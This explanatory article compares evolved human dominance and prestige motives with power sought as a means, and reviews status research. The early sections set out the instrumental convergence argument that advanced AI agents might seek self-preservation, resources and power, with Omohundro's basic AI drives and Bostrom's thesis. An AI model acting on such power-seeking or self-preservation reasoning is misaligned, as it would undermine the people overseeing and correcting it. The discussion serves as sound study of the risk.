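# Why humans seek power and whether AI would: evolved prestige and dominance motives compared with power sought as a means

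## What does it mean to want power as an end or as a means?

Power-seeking is behaviour that gains or keeps power, whatever the motive. Psychologists and biologists study it in people and other social animals, and since about 2008 artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have debated whether advanced AI systems would do it too. Evolutionary psychologists hold that natural selection gave people a desire for high standing in their group, which they win by frightening others (dominance) or earning their admiration (prestige). Machines have no such ancestry. But power also helps with almost anything a person might want to do, so anyone who can plan ahead has a reason to acquire some, and a machine that plans might have the same reason. How much we can learn about AI from the human case therefore depends on how far people want power for itself rather than for what it brings.

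The German sociologist Max Weber drew this distinction in *Politics as a Vocation* (Weber, 1919), a Munich lecture that the critical edition dates to 28 January 1919 (Weber, 2019). He said that people active in politics strive for power either as a means to other aims, idealistic or selfish, or as "power for power's sake", to enjoy the "prestige-feeling" it gives. The phrase "power for power's sake" comes from the 1946 translation by Hans Gerth and C. Wright Mills. The German in *Politik als Beruf* (Weber, 1926) is "um ihrer selbst willen", literally "for its own sake".

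Weber thought politicians needed a taste for power. He called power their "unavoidable means" and counted a "power instinct" among their normal qualities. He objected when striving for power stopped serving a cause and became "purely personal self-intoxication". Two ministers may fight equally hard for the same office, and their campaigns may look identical, even if one wants to pass a tariff reform and the other wants to enjoy holding the office.

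### Power, rank, status, influence and autonomy

Scholars use terms about power loosely. In *Social Hierarchy*, Magee and Galinsky (2008) reviewed research on power, inequality, authority and related subjects, and were surprised by how few works defined hierarchy. Five terms therefore need defining.

- Power is the ability to bring about the outcomes one wants. It includes control over resources, such as money, land or computers, and control over what other people do.
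- Rank is a person's or animal's relative influence and access to resources within a group, however the holder came by it.
- Status is rank as others recognise it, whether they defer out of fear or out of respect.
- Influence is the ability to change what others do, by consent or by coercion.
- Autonomy is freedom from other people's control over one's own outcomes.

Psychologists often define status more narrowly. In *Power, status, and hierarchy*, van Kleef and Cheng (2020) treat power and status as two bases of human rank. Power rests on the capacity to control resources and outcomes, both one's own and other people's, while status rests on respect and esteem. Magee and Galinsky make nearly the same distinction. A gang leader whom the neighbourhood fears and despises has power but little status by this definition, though he has status in the broader sense because everyone recognises his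 position and gives way to him. A psychologist who reports that people want status therefore usually means that they want respect, and they may or may not also enjoy being feared.

Magee and Galinsky define a hierarchy as a rank order, explicit or implicit, on some dimension that the group values, so rank need not appear on an organisation chart. The dimension varies between groups. They cite research in which conscientious people rose in an engineering firm and extraverts rose in a consulting firm. Informal hierarchies form quickly. Differences in how much people contribute emerge within minutes of a group's first meeting, and members tend to agree on each other's rank.

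Power, unlike rank and status, does not require a group. A castaway with tools and seeds has more power than a castaway without them, though neither has anyone to outrank. So an agent with no interest in rank or status could still find power useful.

A person can also have autonomy without influence, or the reverse. Someone with enough savings to quit any job has a good deal of autonomy but may have no influence over anyone. A minister in a shaky coalition can change the lives of millions while depending every week on the goodwill of a dozen rivals. Power can supply both autonomy and influence, so it is hard to tell which one a person wants just from the fact that they seek power.

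### Terminal and instrumental motives

A terminal motive is a desire for something for its own sake, while an instrumental motive is a desire for something only because it helps to obtain something else. Most people want a train ticket only because it lets them travel, but they want their friends' company at least partly for its own sake. Writers on AI often call the object of a terminal motive a "final goal".

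People want something as an end if they would still pursue it without the benefits it brings, and as a means if they would not. The philosopher Nick Bostrom notes in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that a great many people have the goal of filing a tax return, because filing averts trouble that would get in the way of their other goals. Hardly anyone would file if there were no trouble to avert, so the motive is instrumental, however common it is and however diligently people act on it.

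Suppose a retired executive has the authority to approve bookings at a club she never visits. The post no longer pays her, nobody outside the club's office knows she holds it, and her decisions don't affect anything she cares about. If she would still give up something to keep the authority, she has a terminal motive for power. If she resigns when the salary stops, she wanted the salary, and if she resigns on learning that the members will never hear her name, she wanted status.

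Real cases are seldom this clear, partly because power is useful for so many things. An experimenter who removes a position's pay may leave its reputation, and removing both may still leave the protection it gives against future misfortune. Someone who keeps power after its obvious benefits have gone may be keeping it as insurance, which is an instrumental motive. People also keep power out of habit, or because they haven't noticed that the benefit has gone. Keeping power is good evidence of a terminal motive only when the person knows it will bring them nothing more and has had time to adjust.

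The pleasure of having power, which Weber calls "prestige-feeling", should not count as a separate benefit. If it did, power would look like a means to that feeling, and hardly any motive would qualify as terminal, because getting what one wants usually feels good. A sensible test removes the outward benefits of power and leaves the feeling in place. By that test, Weber's vain politician has a terminal motive, though the word "prestige" suggests that he may want recognition more than control. One could find out by leaving him in control, hiding this from everyone else, and seeing whether he was still satisfied.

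Many people will want power both as an end and as a means. Without its benefits, they would pursue power less keenly but would not stop, and the size of the drop would roughly measure how much of their motive was instrumental. Observing people who still receive the benefits cannot provide that measure. Van Kleef and Cheng note that researchers have called the desire for rank a fundamental human motive, and they also cite a review according to which people want rank for its benefits, including autonomy, self-esteem, social acceptance and access to resources. Both descriptions fit a person who gains these benefits while rising in a hierarchy.

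Motives can also change. Bostrom describes people who decide to have a child without much liking children, correctly predicting that they will come to value the child for its own sake. Someone might likewise seek power as a means, then come to value it for its own sake and find it very hard to give up.

### Why a trait evolved and what a person wants

Biologists distinguish the ultimate cause of a behavioural trait (why natural selection favoured it) from its proximate cause (the mechanism that produces the behaviour in a living animal). For a motive, the proximate cause is what the animal or person wants.

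People seek out sugar because it tastes good, which is the proximate cause. It tastes good because ancestors who sought out sweet food got more energy and left more descendants, which is the ultimate cause. People can want cake without wanting energy or descendants, and they happily drink sweetened water with no calories. By the removal test, the desire for sweetness is therefore terminal even though it has an evolutionary explanation, since people still pursue sweetness without the calories that are the reason the taste evolved.

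The claim that status helped our ancestors reproduce is about an ultimate cause. It does not mean that people seek status in order to reproduce, and someone who has decided against children may want it as much as anyone. An evolved drive is a terminal motive that natural selection produced because acting on it tended to raise reproductive success. People can have the drive without knowing or caring why it evolved.

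An evolutionary benefit also doesn't show which kind of motive people have. Natural selection could have given humans a desire for rank itself. Or it could have given them desires for food, safety and sex, along with a good general ability to plan, which they used to work out that rank helps with all of these. Either way, people would compete for rank, and rank would have helped their ancestors. But if rank stopped helping, people with an evolved drive for it would go on competing, while people who had only reasoned their way to it would lose interest.

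An agent can acquire a terminal motive because it is useful, even without evolution. In a 2008 talk, later transcribed, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro described an agent that benefits from changing its own goals, an idea he credits to Carl Shulman (Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*). The agent adds a desire to retaliate against anyone who harms it, even when retaliating would leave it worse off, and lets its rivals see the change. The rivals leave it alone because they know the threat is sincere. The agent had an instrumental reason for acquiring the desire, but the desire itself is terminal, so if deterrence failed, the agent would retaliate to its own detriment. Natural selection has no foresight, but it can also give an animal a desire that is useful on average and persists when it isn't.

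### Instrumental convergence

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that means such as survival, resources and power would be useful for many different final goals. An agent that wants to win at chess and an agent that wants to cure a disease both fail if someone switches them off, and both can usually do more with more energy and computing resources. A capable agent could therefore reason its way to seeking power without wanting power for its own sake.

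The idea goes back to Omohundro (2008), who argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless their designers counteracted the tendency. Bostrom named the thesis in 2012 and stated it more generally. He argued that certain intermediate goals would raise an agent's chance of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He discussed self-preservation, keeping one's goals intact, better thinking, better technology and more resources. He did not list power itself, although most of these would add to an agent's power in the broad sense.

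Readers can easily confuse Omohundro's "drives" with evolved drives. Omohundro (2013) explains in *Rational agents have universal drives* that he used the word for instrumental subgoals because they appear in such a wide variety of systems, and that he compared them to human and animal drives only in that both are tendencies. Bostrom thought the term unhelpful because it suggests an inner tug that willpower sometimes resists, which was the point of his example about tax returns. A "basic AI drive" is thus an instrumental motive, unlike an evolved drive, which is terminal.

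Even if power would be useful to an agent, the agent might not pursue it, because power has costs and other means may serve better. The thesis also doesn't establish how much power the agent would pursue. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking (2026)* makes this point with human examples: most people sometimes pursue money and other forms of power, far fewer would rob a bank, and very few seek permanent control over humanity. The philosopher Christian Tarsney modeled the thesis formally in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). He found at least some truth in it but doubted how much it can predict, since one can't always tell which option gives an agent more power without knowing the agent's final goals.

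### What the human case can show about AI

Human ambition is weak evidence about AI if it is mostly an evolved desire for rank, because natural selection never shaped AI. The AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador have argued similarly that AI would have no urge to dominate. But if people mostly seek power because they reason that it is useful, an AI that can plan could reach the same conclusion. Bostrom accepts much of the first view. He would expect even an intelligent alien to have some recognisable motives, because it too would have evolved, but he thinks an artificial mind need not care at all about reputation or rivalry for their own sake. He also notes that people accumulate wealth far beyond their needs largely for social reasons, such as gaining status and mates. He still rejects the conclusion that a superintelligent machine outside the human social contest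 would settle for modest resources, because with mature technology it could use matter and energy for almost any purpose. His case for expecting an AI to seek power therefore rests on power's usefulness and would hold even if human ambition were entirely evolved. Whether human ambition evolved would still matter to anyone who expects AI to seek power because people do.

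## How do dominance and prestige differ as routes to rank?

Any claim that people evolved to want rank depends partly on how they get it. They can gain it through dominance, by making others fear them, or through prestige, by winning others' admiration. *Two Ways to the Top* (Cheng, Tracy and colleagues, 2013) illustrates the difference with two American executives. Henry Ford II, who ran the Ford Motor Company for decades after the Second World War, relied on dominance. He humiliated and punished employees at will, and told people who challenged him that his name was on the building. Warren Buffett, as head of the investment company Berkshire Hathaway, relied on prestige. He steered his executives without controlling every decision, and business leaders travelled to Nebraska for his advice.

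### Why animals yield to likely winners

Dominance is a much older route to rank than prestige. In 1922 Thorleif Schjelderup-Ebbe reported that in a pair of chickens one bird usually pecks and the other doesn't peck back, and the phrase "pecking order" comes from his work. Zeng, Cheng and Henrich (2022), in *Dominance in Humans*, note that such pairs often form a single ranking, and that this happens in a great many species, including chimpanzees and bonobos. A subordinate loses food every time it gives way, so biologists needed to explain why it doesn't fight.

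They explain it with the Hawk–Dove game, which has the same structure as Chicken. Two animals find some food, and each can either fight for all of it (play Hawk) or refuse to fight (play Dove). Two Doves split the food, a Hawk takes everything from a Dove, and two Hawks fight until one is injured and the other wins the food. Suppose the food is worth 4 units and an injury means losing 10. Two equally strong Hawks each have an even chance of gaining 4 or losing 10, so each loses 3 on average. A Dove that meets a Hawk gets nothing, which is better than losing 3. But a Hawk that meets a Dove gets 4, while a second Dove would get only 2. So an animal does best to fight an opponent that will yield and to yield to one that will fight.

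If each animal had to play either Hawk or Dove for life, natural selection would produce a mixture. When the food is worth V to an animal and an injury loses it C, with C larger than V, the population settles with a fraction V/C playing Hawk, which is 40% in this example. Both types then average 1.2 units per meeting, because Hawks injure each other when they meet. Animals that can vary their behaviour do better by following a convention. Under the convention biologists call "bourgeois", the animal that reaches the food first plays Hawk and the latecomer plays Dove. There are no fights, and an animal that arrives first half the time averages 2 units. A latecomer that played Hawk would start a fight and lose 3 units on average, so the convention holds even though arriving first has nothing to do with strength.

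The case for yielding is even clearer when one animal is stronger. If the stronger animal wins four fights out of five, it can expect to gain 1.2 units from fighting, and the weaker can expect to lose 7.2. If the weaker animal yields at once, the stronger gets all 4 units and the weaker loses nothing, so both do better than by fighting. The weaker animal should still fight when enough is at stake. If it were starving and the food were worth 50 units to it, a one-in-five chance of winning would justify the risk.

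Animals that live together have these disputes repeatedly, and a hierarchy forms once they can predict who would win. They may judge by body size, a visible sign of good condition or the results of earlier fights. An animal that has lost to the same rival several times can reasonably expect to lose again, so it gives way, and eventually the rival only needs to threaten. In some species rank depends on age, time in the group or inheritance, and these conventions prevent fights just as first arrival does. Dominance is therefore a relationship between two animals, so an animal can dominate one neighbour and yield to another.

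Every animal in this game wants only the food, and it ends up with a rank just because the others expect fighting it to harm them.

Subordinates can also limit how much they give up. Zeng and colleagues point out that subordinates often groom dominant animals, share food with them or help them hunt, and can stop doing so. They can also leave the group or gang up in a levelling coalition, which reduces the advantages of high rank without changing who holds it.

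Language and weapons make human dominance harder to sustain. People can plan an attack on a bully together, and a weak person with a poisoned arrow can kill a strong one. Hunter-gatherer communities first criticise and ridicule domineering members, and may later ostracise or even execute them. In modern societies, people seldom dominate others by fighting and more often do so by controlling something others need, such as a job.

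### Deference in exchange for learning

In *The evolution of prestige* (2001), the anthropologists Henrich and Gil-White argued that humans developed a second kind of rank because they learn so much from each other. A young hunter who learned to track game by trial and error might go hungry in the meantime. Copying someone who already knows how is less risky, and copying the best hunter is better than copying an average one. Natural selection therefore favoured people who could pick out the most successful members of their group and copy them.

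To copy a difficult skill well, a learner has to spend a lot of time near an expert, who is free to send the learner away. Learners needed something to offer, and Henrich and Gil-White think that learners evolved a tendency to ingratiate themselves with the people they copied. They praise experts, do them favours and defer to them, and in return the experts let them stay. The best experts are scarce and attract many learners, who compete for access by offering more deference, so these experts rise to the top of the group. Experts can accept this arrangement because knowledge, unlike food, doesn't run out when people share it.

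Learners who can't yet judge skill themselves can look at whom others defer to. This saves time, but it can mislead them. According to *Social hierarchies and social networks in humans*, a review of research on rank, the more people rely on each other's opinions, the further a person's status can drift from their real quality. Researchers at the 2024 conference of the Cultural Evolution Society described a large online experiment in which people's readiness to follow the prestigious gave a few individuals most of the influence. These leaders were usually, but not always, skilled. Prestige can thus be very unequal even though nobody forces anyone to defer.

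People fear a dominant person and avoid him when they can, whereas they want to be near a prestigious person because they admire him. Cheng and colleagues expect followers of a prestigious person to shift their opinions towards his, and sometimes to go along with his wishes despite disagreeing, to stay in his favour. People comply with a dominant person to protect something they value more, such as their safety or livelihood, and they needn't change their minds.

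Prestige also depends on what followers think of a person's motives. *Be careful what you wish for* reports five preregistered studies in which people gave less status to those they thought wanted it badly, mainly because they saw them as selfish. The penalty shrank when the person also seemed to care about others. Someone who seeks prestige therefore has a reason to hide the desire for it. Someone who rules by fear has less need to, since threats work whether or not anyone approves of the motive.

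The same person can use both routes. In an example from Cheng and colleagues, some students obey a schoolteacher because she controls rewards and punishments, and others because they respect her knowledge.

### Competence, conflict or both

Before the two-route account, researchers mostly explained human rank in one of two ways. Competence theorists hold that groups give rank to members who seem able and willing to help. They think bullying fails because it makes a person look less valuable to the group, but they allow that confident people may gain rank by seeming more capable than they are. Conflict theorists hold that people gain rank as other animals do, through aggression and intimidation, and that others give way because resisting would leave them worse off.

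Cheng and colleagues cite evidence for both prestige and dominance as routes to rank. In some experiments, people gained influence by making good suggestions, being experts or giving generously to a shared fund. Other research links leadership to forceful behaviour. In a survey, nearly half of men and women gave concern for status or reputation as the main reason for their last act of aggression. This shows that people use aggression with rank in mind, but not that they gain rank by it.

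The primatologist Bernard Chapais complicated the contrast between dominance and prestige in *Competence and the evolutionary origins of status and power in humans* (2015). Durkee, Lukaszewski and Buss draw on his work in *Psychological foundations of human status allocation* (2020) to argue that dominating people usually takes competence too, for instance in fighting, arguing or manipulating. A strong fighter frightens people in his own group but is also useful to them when another group attacks, so either dominance or prestige could explain his rank if it is high.

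To tell the theories apart, researchers need to measure fear and respect separately in the same group and test whether each is associated with rank when the other is held constant. If competence theorists are right, frightening people should add nothing to a person's rank, or should reduce it. If conflict theorists are right, fear should raise rank and respect should have no effect. If the two-route account is right, both should raise rank.

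### Rank among strangers

Cheng and colleagues ran this test with 191 students at the University of British Columbia, randomly assigning them to 36 groups of four to six strangers. Half the groups were all male and half all female. Each student privately ranked 15 items, such as oxygen tanks and signal flares, by how useful they would be after a crash landing on the moon. The group then had 20 minutes to agree on a joint ranking, and each member could earn five dollars if the group's answer scored well.

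Afterwards the students rated each other from 1 to 7 on eight statements measuring dominance, including "I am afraid of him/her", and eight measuring prestige, including "I respect and admire him/her". Cheng and colleagues measured influence in three ways. First, group members rated how far each person had led the task, received attention and had high status. Second, two research assistants who didn't know the hypotheses watched the videos and made their own ratings. Third, the researchers took the gap between a student's private ranking of each of the 15 items and the group's final ranking, then added up the gaps. A smaller total meant that the group's ranking was closer to the student's own.

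Dominance and prestige were almost completely unrelated (a correlation of 0.01), so intimidating students were about as likely to be admired as other students. The table shows how each correlated with influence and with liking.

| Measure | Dominance | Prestige |
|---|---|---|
| Influence, rated by group members | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Influence, rated by outside observers | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Influence on the group's final ranking | 0.17 | 0.17 |
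| Likability, rated by group members | −0.06 | 0.73 |
| Likability, rated by outside observers | −0.18 | 0.38 |

Dominance and prestige were both associated with more influence on every measure, including when Cheng and colleagues analysed them together. Each extra point on either scale was associated with a final ranking about four places closer to the student's own, when the average total gap was 38. The pattern was much the same for men and women. Group members liked prestigious students a great deal and were neutral about dominant ones, whom the outside observers slightly disliked, but likability was unrelated to how far a student shifted the group's ranking.

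These results count against both of the older theories, but the evidence is stronger for how influential students seemed than for how much they changed the final ranking. Dominance and prestige together accounted for 84% of the variation in how influential students seemed to their groups, but only 12% in how far they moved the final ranking. The first figure is probably high partly because the same people rated dominance, prestige and influence, and someone who thinks a classmate took charge may mark her high on both dominance and leadership. When Cheng and colleagues used the observers' ratings of dominance and prestige instead, the correlations with the final ranking fell to 0.11 and 0.13, and neither was statistically significant.

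The experiment may also have captured little fear. The average dominance score was 2.34 out of 7, and the observers measured dominance by how "bossy and pushy" a student was. The students were strangers who would part after one session and had little power to hurt each other. The experiment shows that pushy people, like admired ones, can sway a group, but it is weaker evidence about people who rule by serious threats. It also can't establish that either dominance or prestige caused the influence, because the researchers didn't manipulate anyone's behaviour.

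In a second study, Cheng and colleagues measured attention, which many researchers treat as a sign of rank. They tracked the eyes of 59 other students as each watched six 20-second clips of three people from one of the original groups. The students were asked to imagine being in the room and consider whom they would want to work with, and they later rated the three people. Each extra point of dominance went with 1.60 more seconds of looking over the two minutes of video, and each extra point of prestige with 1.94 more seconds, after adjusting for how long each person spoke and where they sat. Likability again made no difference.

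Cheng and colleagues suggest that people watch dominant individuals in case they attack and prestigious ones to learn from them. Looking times can't confirm this, because a wary viewer and one who wants to learn may look at someone for equally long. The students judged quickly, and their ratings agreed closely with those of the people who had been in the room, with correlations of 0.79 for dominance and 0.66 for prestige, although only 12 people appeared in the clips.

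### How each route fares over a semester

Strangers judge each other mostly on first impressions, which may favour people who talk forcefully. Redhead, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *On the dynamics of social hierarchy*, therefore followed 263 students in 66 randomly assigned groups of three to five for a 16-week semester. The groups worked together for four hours a week on a project worth 30% of the course grade, and members rated each other's dominance, prestige and rank in weeks 2, 6, 10 and 16.

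At the first rating, prestige and dominance were both associated with higher rank, as they had been in the laboratory. Their partial correlations with rank were 0.32 and 0.20, each with the other held constant. Students who gained prestige after that tended to gain rank later, with an estimated effect of 0.33 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.66). The estimate for dominance was 0.12, and its interval included zero (−0.09 to 0.38). On average over the semester, prestige had a correlation of 0.78 with rank, while dominance had essentially none.

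Redhead and colleagues call their long-term result for dominance inconclusive, because the interval includes both zero and modest positive effects. The result therefore doesn't show that dominance stops working once people know each other. Their measure of dominance was also noisier than their measure of prestige, which would make a real effect harder to detect. The setting did little to favour dominance either, since the students were all peers, nobody was formally in charge, and everyone needed the others to do their share. Redhead and colleagues expect dominance to last longer in groups where violence is normal, in groups at war and in organisations that give some members formal control over rewards and punishments.

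Their other main finding is that rank raised later prestige (estimated effect 1.10) much more than prestige raised later rank. Students seem to have come to admire teammates partly because those teammates already had influence. This fits the idea that people take others' deference as a clue to who is worth following. So researchers who measure prestige and rank only once can mistake a result of rank for its cause. In the moon experiment, some students may have seemed admirable because they had ended up leading, which would make prestige look more effective than it was.

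In *Dominance, prestige, and the role of leveling in human social hierarchy*, Cheng concludes that intimidation can produce compliance but that hierarchies built on it are less stable.

### Benefits and costs in fourteen countries

Durkee and colleagues compared the theories with a different method. They used ratings from 2,751 people, most of them college students, in 14 countries, including Brazil, China, Eritrea, Estonia and Zimbabwe. The raters had judged how 240 traits, acts and events would change a man's or woman's "status and reputation" among their peers, on a scale from −4 to +4. The list included "being physically strong", "doing work for charity" and "being mean or nasty to others".

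Durkee and colleagues then recruited 515 Americans online, of whom 425 passed the attention checks. Each participant rated every item on one of four questions. The two questions about benefits were whether a person with this trait was likely to be an asset to others and whether they would sacrifice their own welfare for other people's. The two about costs were whether the person could harm and punish their peers and whether they would use aggression and intimidation to get their own way.

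On its own, each of the four qualities went with higher status. That is unsurprising, since many things that make people dangerous, such as strength, also make them useful. Durkee and colleagues then estimated the effect of each quality with the other three held constant, and found that a trait that makes someone more frightening, but no more useful, barely raises status. A one-standard-deviation increase in the ability or willingness to provide benefits went with an increase in status of between 0.28 and 0.60 standard deviations. For the ability to inflict costs, the increase was 0.11 for men and 0.06 for women, and the figure for women was too small to distinguish from zero. Willingness to inflict costs had no reliable effect for either sex. The four ratings together explained 90% of the variation in status.

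Durkee and colleagues conclude that competence theorists are largely right and that the two-route account needs revision. They accept that strong, assertive people often have high rank, but argue that groups give it to them because they can protect the group or control its troublemakers. A person who is merely dangerous can expect the others to unite against him. Durkee and colleagues think pure coercion works better when a coalition uses it against outsiders, because the coalition's members share the gains.

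The study is impressively broad, but it measured what people think raises status, which may differ from what does. Cheng and colleagues had warned about this years earlier, using marriage as an example. Couples say that an accommodating way of talking helps a spouse gain influence, yet spouses who talk that way have less say in decisions. The wording of the questions may also have contributed to the result. Asking whether someone is "an asset" comes close to asking whether people would think well of them, and the question about aggression described someone who pursues their own interests instead of what others want. Durkee and colleagues acknowledge that all the judgements about benefits and costs came from Americans.

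"Status and reputation" also sounds more like respect than influence. People who obey a frightening boss would probably say his bullying had lowered his reputation. If so, Durkee and colleagues could be right about whom people respect, and Cheng and colleagues about who has influence.

### How much room is left for coercion?

Zeng and colleagues wrote their review partly in answer to Durkee, Chapais and other researchers who give coercion little or no role in human rank. They accept that human societies restrain bullies, but argue that people still have a psychology for dominance, which our ancestors probably shared with the ancestors of chimpanzees and bonobos. They cite experiments in which babies aged six to ten months expect a larger or stronger character to get its way. Before their first birthday, babies also seem to grasp that if A dominates B and B dominates C, A will dominate C.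 Human displays of pride and shame resemble other primates' displays of threat and submission.

The infant studies are good evidence that people recognise dominance very early, but a baby's ability to predict that the big character will win doesn't show that intimidating adults gain lasting rank. Durkee and colleagues agree that humans have mechanisms for deferring to stronger individuals. The two sides disagree about how often coercion succeeds once people can talk to each other, form alliances and leave. The behaviour of hunter-gatherers partly supports both sides. A community that ridicules or kills its bullies has made bullying a poor strategy, but it would have little reason to do so if nobody ever gained anything by bullying.

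In research so far, prestige has generally worked better than dominance as a route to rank in groups of equals who have to cooperate, especially as members get to know each other. The research is much less informative about prisons, armies or dictatorships, where people can't easily leave and someone controls the means of punishment.

Zeng and colleagues also argue that the two routes often merge in one person, which makes the effect of coercion hard to isolate. A prestigious leader attracts followers, who can then punish anyone he turns against. People may mistake a domineering manner for competence and willingly defer to someone they would have resisted as a bully. Formal office can also merge the two routes. A surgeon promoted for her skill gains a say over her juniors' careers, and they may defer to her because they admire her, because they fear for their jobs, or for both reasons.

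## Do people want status for its own sake?

People who gain rank by frightening or impressing others might want only the salary that comes with it. To find out whether people want rank itself, researchers need to know how they behave when it brings them little or nothing else. Anderson, Hildreth and Howland (2015) made the most thorough attempt to answer this question for status, one kind of rank. In *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?*, they reviewed research from psychology, sociology, anthropology, economics and public health, and concluded that the desire for status is fundamental.

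The review defines status as the respect, admiration and voluntary deference that people give to someone who seems able to help them reach their goals. This is close to prestige. The review excludes studies of dominance, and it says that few scholars, if any, think people have a basic need to gain influence through fear. It therefore can't show whether anyone wants to be feared for its own sake.

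Anderson and colleagues took four criteria for a fundamental motive from earlier theories of motivation:

- Satisfying the motive, or failing to, should affect people's happiness and health over the long term.
- The motive should direct people's attention, emotions and behaviour in many different settings.
- The motive should not derive from some other motive.
- The motive should appear in people of different cultures, ages, sexes and personalities.

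Only the third criterion comes close to testing whether people want status for its own sake. A purely instrumental motive could meet the other three. Most people, for example, want money for what it buys, yet lacking it makes them miserable, they constantly work for it and worry about it, and all this is true in nearly every country.

### Happiness, health and effort

People whom others respect tend to be happier. In research by Anderson and co-authors on friendship groups, workplaces and neighbourhoods, the standardised association between status and happiness averaged 0.45. Business students became happier if their status rose when they moved from university to a job, and less happy if it fell. Louis Tay and Ed Diener surveyed more than 60,000 people in 123 countries and found that feeling respected predicted people's long-term feelings better than having their other needs met did.

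Most of the findings on health come from studies that ask people to mark their standing in their own community on a drawing of a ten-rung ladder. Those who place themselves lower report more depression and anxiety and have worse cardiovascular health. Sheldon Cohen exposed 106 people to a cold virus and quarantined them for five days, and those lower on the ladder were more likely to develop an infection. Anderson and colleagues report that the association between ladder position and health held in every study that adjusted for income, education and occupation, and in every one that adjusted for habits such as smoking and diet.

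Most of this evidence is correlational, and illness or unhappiness could also cause people to lose the respect of others. A few experiments avoid this problem. Mark Leary and his co-authors gave people false reports of how many members of their group had nominated them as leader, and people told they had more nominations thought better of themselves. But such an experiment can only show a short-term effect on self-esteem, and no study has randomly assigned people to low status for decades.

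Even if status improves health, people may not want it for its own sake. Respected people get better access to scarce resources, more say in decisions and exemption from some duties. These advantages could make them healthier even if they didn't care about respect.

In one company, all the vice presidents started with the same office and a desk set with one pen. After one of them switched to a two-pen set, it took only four days for all of them to work their way up to three pens. In a British survey of 1,500 office workers, seven in ten said they would give up a pay rise for a grander job title. Filing clerks, for example, liked the title "data storage specialist". People also give more to a shared fund when others can see what they give.

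Losing face affects the body too. In Sally Dickerson and Margaret Kemeny's analysis of 208 stress experiments, tasks on which other people might judge someone badly, such as mental arithmetic in front of an audience, raised the stress hormone cortisol more than three times as much as tasks without that threat. People with high status seem to react most strongly. Among army recruits in their first six weeks of training, those their peers ranked highest had the largest cortisol responses to such a task.

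Anderson and colleagues suggest that people come to value status more once they have it. In an experiment by Steven Blader and Ya-Ru Chen, participants whom the researchers described as highly respected in their industry cared more than others about whether their negotiating opponent showed them respect. That would fit the idea that people first want status as a means and later want it for its own sake, but people with more status also have more to lose. The evidence from job titles has a similar problem, because a better title may help someone get the next job.

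### Respect compared with acceptance

Some psychologists think people seek respect only because they want others to like and accept them. Anderson and colleagues tested this rival explanation under their third criterion and found that status still predicted happiness, self-esteem and depression among people who were equally well liked.

People also pursue respect in ways that add little to their popularity or harm it. They boast, refuse to ask for help and avoid seeming to copy other people's opinions. In an experiment by Debra Godfrey and her co-authors, participants trying to be liked agreed with their partner, smiled and paid compliments, whereas those trying to seem competent avoided complimenting them. People evidently distinguish the two goals and don't seek respect merely to be liked.

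But Anderson and colleagues tested only one alternative, that people want status as a means to acceptance. They call status "an end in and of itself" after ruling that out, but people might also want respect because it helps them get money, security, influence or autonomy. The review doesn't establish that people would still want respect without those benefits. Anderson and colleagues even say that the rewards of status in modern life would probably make people pursue it whether or not humans had evolved to.

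Research on relative income gets a little closer to the question. When Sara Solnick and David Hemenway asked people to choose between imaginary worlds, many chose to have less in absolute terms if it meant having more than others. They cared most about their relative position in things like attractiveness, intelligence and praise from a supervisor, and least in holiday time. Someone who wanted income only for what it buys would seem to have no reason to choose a smaller income, except that being richer than one's neighbours helps in bidding for scarce things, such as a house near a good school. The people in these studies also didn't have to live with their choices.

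### Paying for rank that buys nothing

A more direct test is to offer people a distinction that leads to nothing else and see whether they will give up a chance at money to get it. Huberman, Loch and Önçüler, in *Status as a Valued Resource*, did this with 80 students at the University of Pennsylvania. They put the students in groups of four and gave each one 30 cards. In the first round, each student handed some cards to the experimenter, who mixed them together and drew one. The student whose card was drawn won the round and entered a lottery for $20. His chance of winning it was the share of his 30 cards he had kept, so a student with 18 left had an 18 in 30 chance. Handing over more cards made a student more likely to win the first round but less likely to win the lottery if he reached it.

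Forty-four of the students played this version of the game. The experimenter told the other 36 at the start that the first-round winner's name would be made public, and encouraged the rest of the group to congratulate the winner. Congratulations couldn't help anyone in the lottery, and the students parted afterwards.

The rules make it possible to work out what a student who wanted only money would do. If he hands over x cards and the other three hand over S between them, his chance of winning the $20 is

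x/(x + S) × (30 − x)/30.

When all four students maximise this, each hands over 90/7 cards, or about 13. A student's best choice is still about 13 if the others hand over 16 or 18 each.

The students actually handed over 16.1 cards on average without the announcement and 17.7 with it, a statistically significant difference. Given what the others did, the average student's extra cards cost about 9 cents in expected winnings without the announcement and about 18 cents with it. The average student therefore gave up money for applause, but only about 10 cents.

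The whole increase came from the men, who went from 16.7 cards to 19.7, while the women stayed at 15.3. Of the five men who won the first round with an announcement, three said it was nice to get applause. Of the four women who won, one made a positive comment and another said she was a bit embarrassed. Huberman and colleagues could not tell whether the women cared less about status or just less about being applauded. They later repeated the experiment in five countries. According to Anderson and colleagues, people in all five gave up money for applause, though the amount varied by country.

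Huberman and colleagues conclude that people pursue status as an end in itself. Their result fits that conclusion, because the men gave up cards for status even without its usual benefits. But the announcement may also have led students to think that the point of the game was to win the first round. Applause conveys warmth as well as respect, so some of them may have wanted the warmth. Students also handed over about three cards too many even when there would be no applause, either because they enjoyed winning or because they misjudged the odds.

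Charness, Masclet and Villeval (2013), in *The Dark Side of Competition for Status*, separated pay from rank. Participants in groups of three spent up to two minutes in each of ten rounds on a tedious task, turning numbers into letters. They could read a magazine instead, and received the equivalent of one euro a round however much they did. Some saw only their own score. Others also saw the scores of their two group members, and in some of these sessions the screen showed a gold medal for the best performer and a donkey hat for the worst. The groups changed at random after every round so that nobody could build a reputation.

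People worked harder when they knew they would see how they ranked. In another version of the experiment, they could also buy themselves up to 20 points after the task, at about five cents each. In a third, they could instead pay to reduce the scores of the other two. Some people paid in each version, although a higher rank could not earn them any money. Sabotage greatly reduced performance, partly by destroying finished work and partly through indirect effects. People from the same school were less inclined to sabotage each other but more inclined to inflate their own scores.

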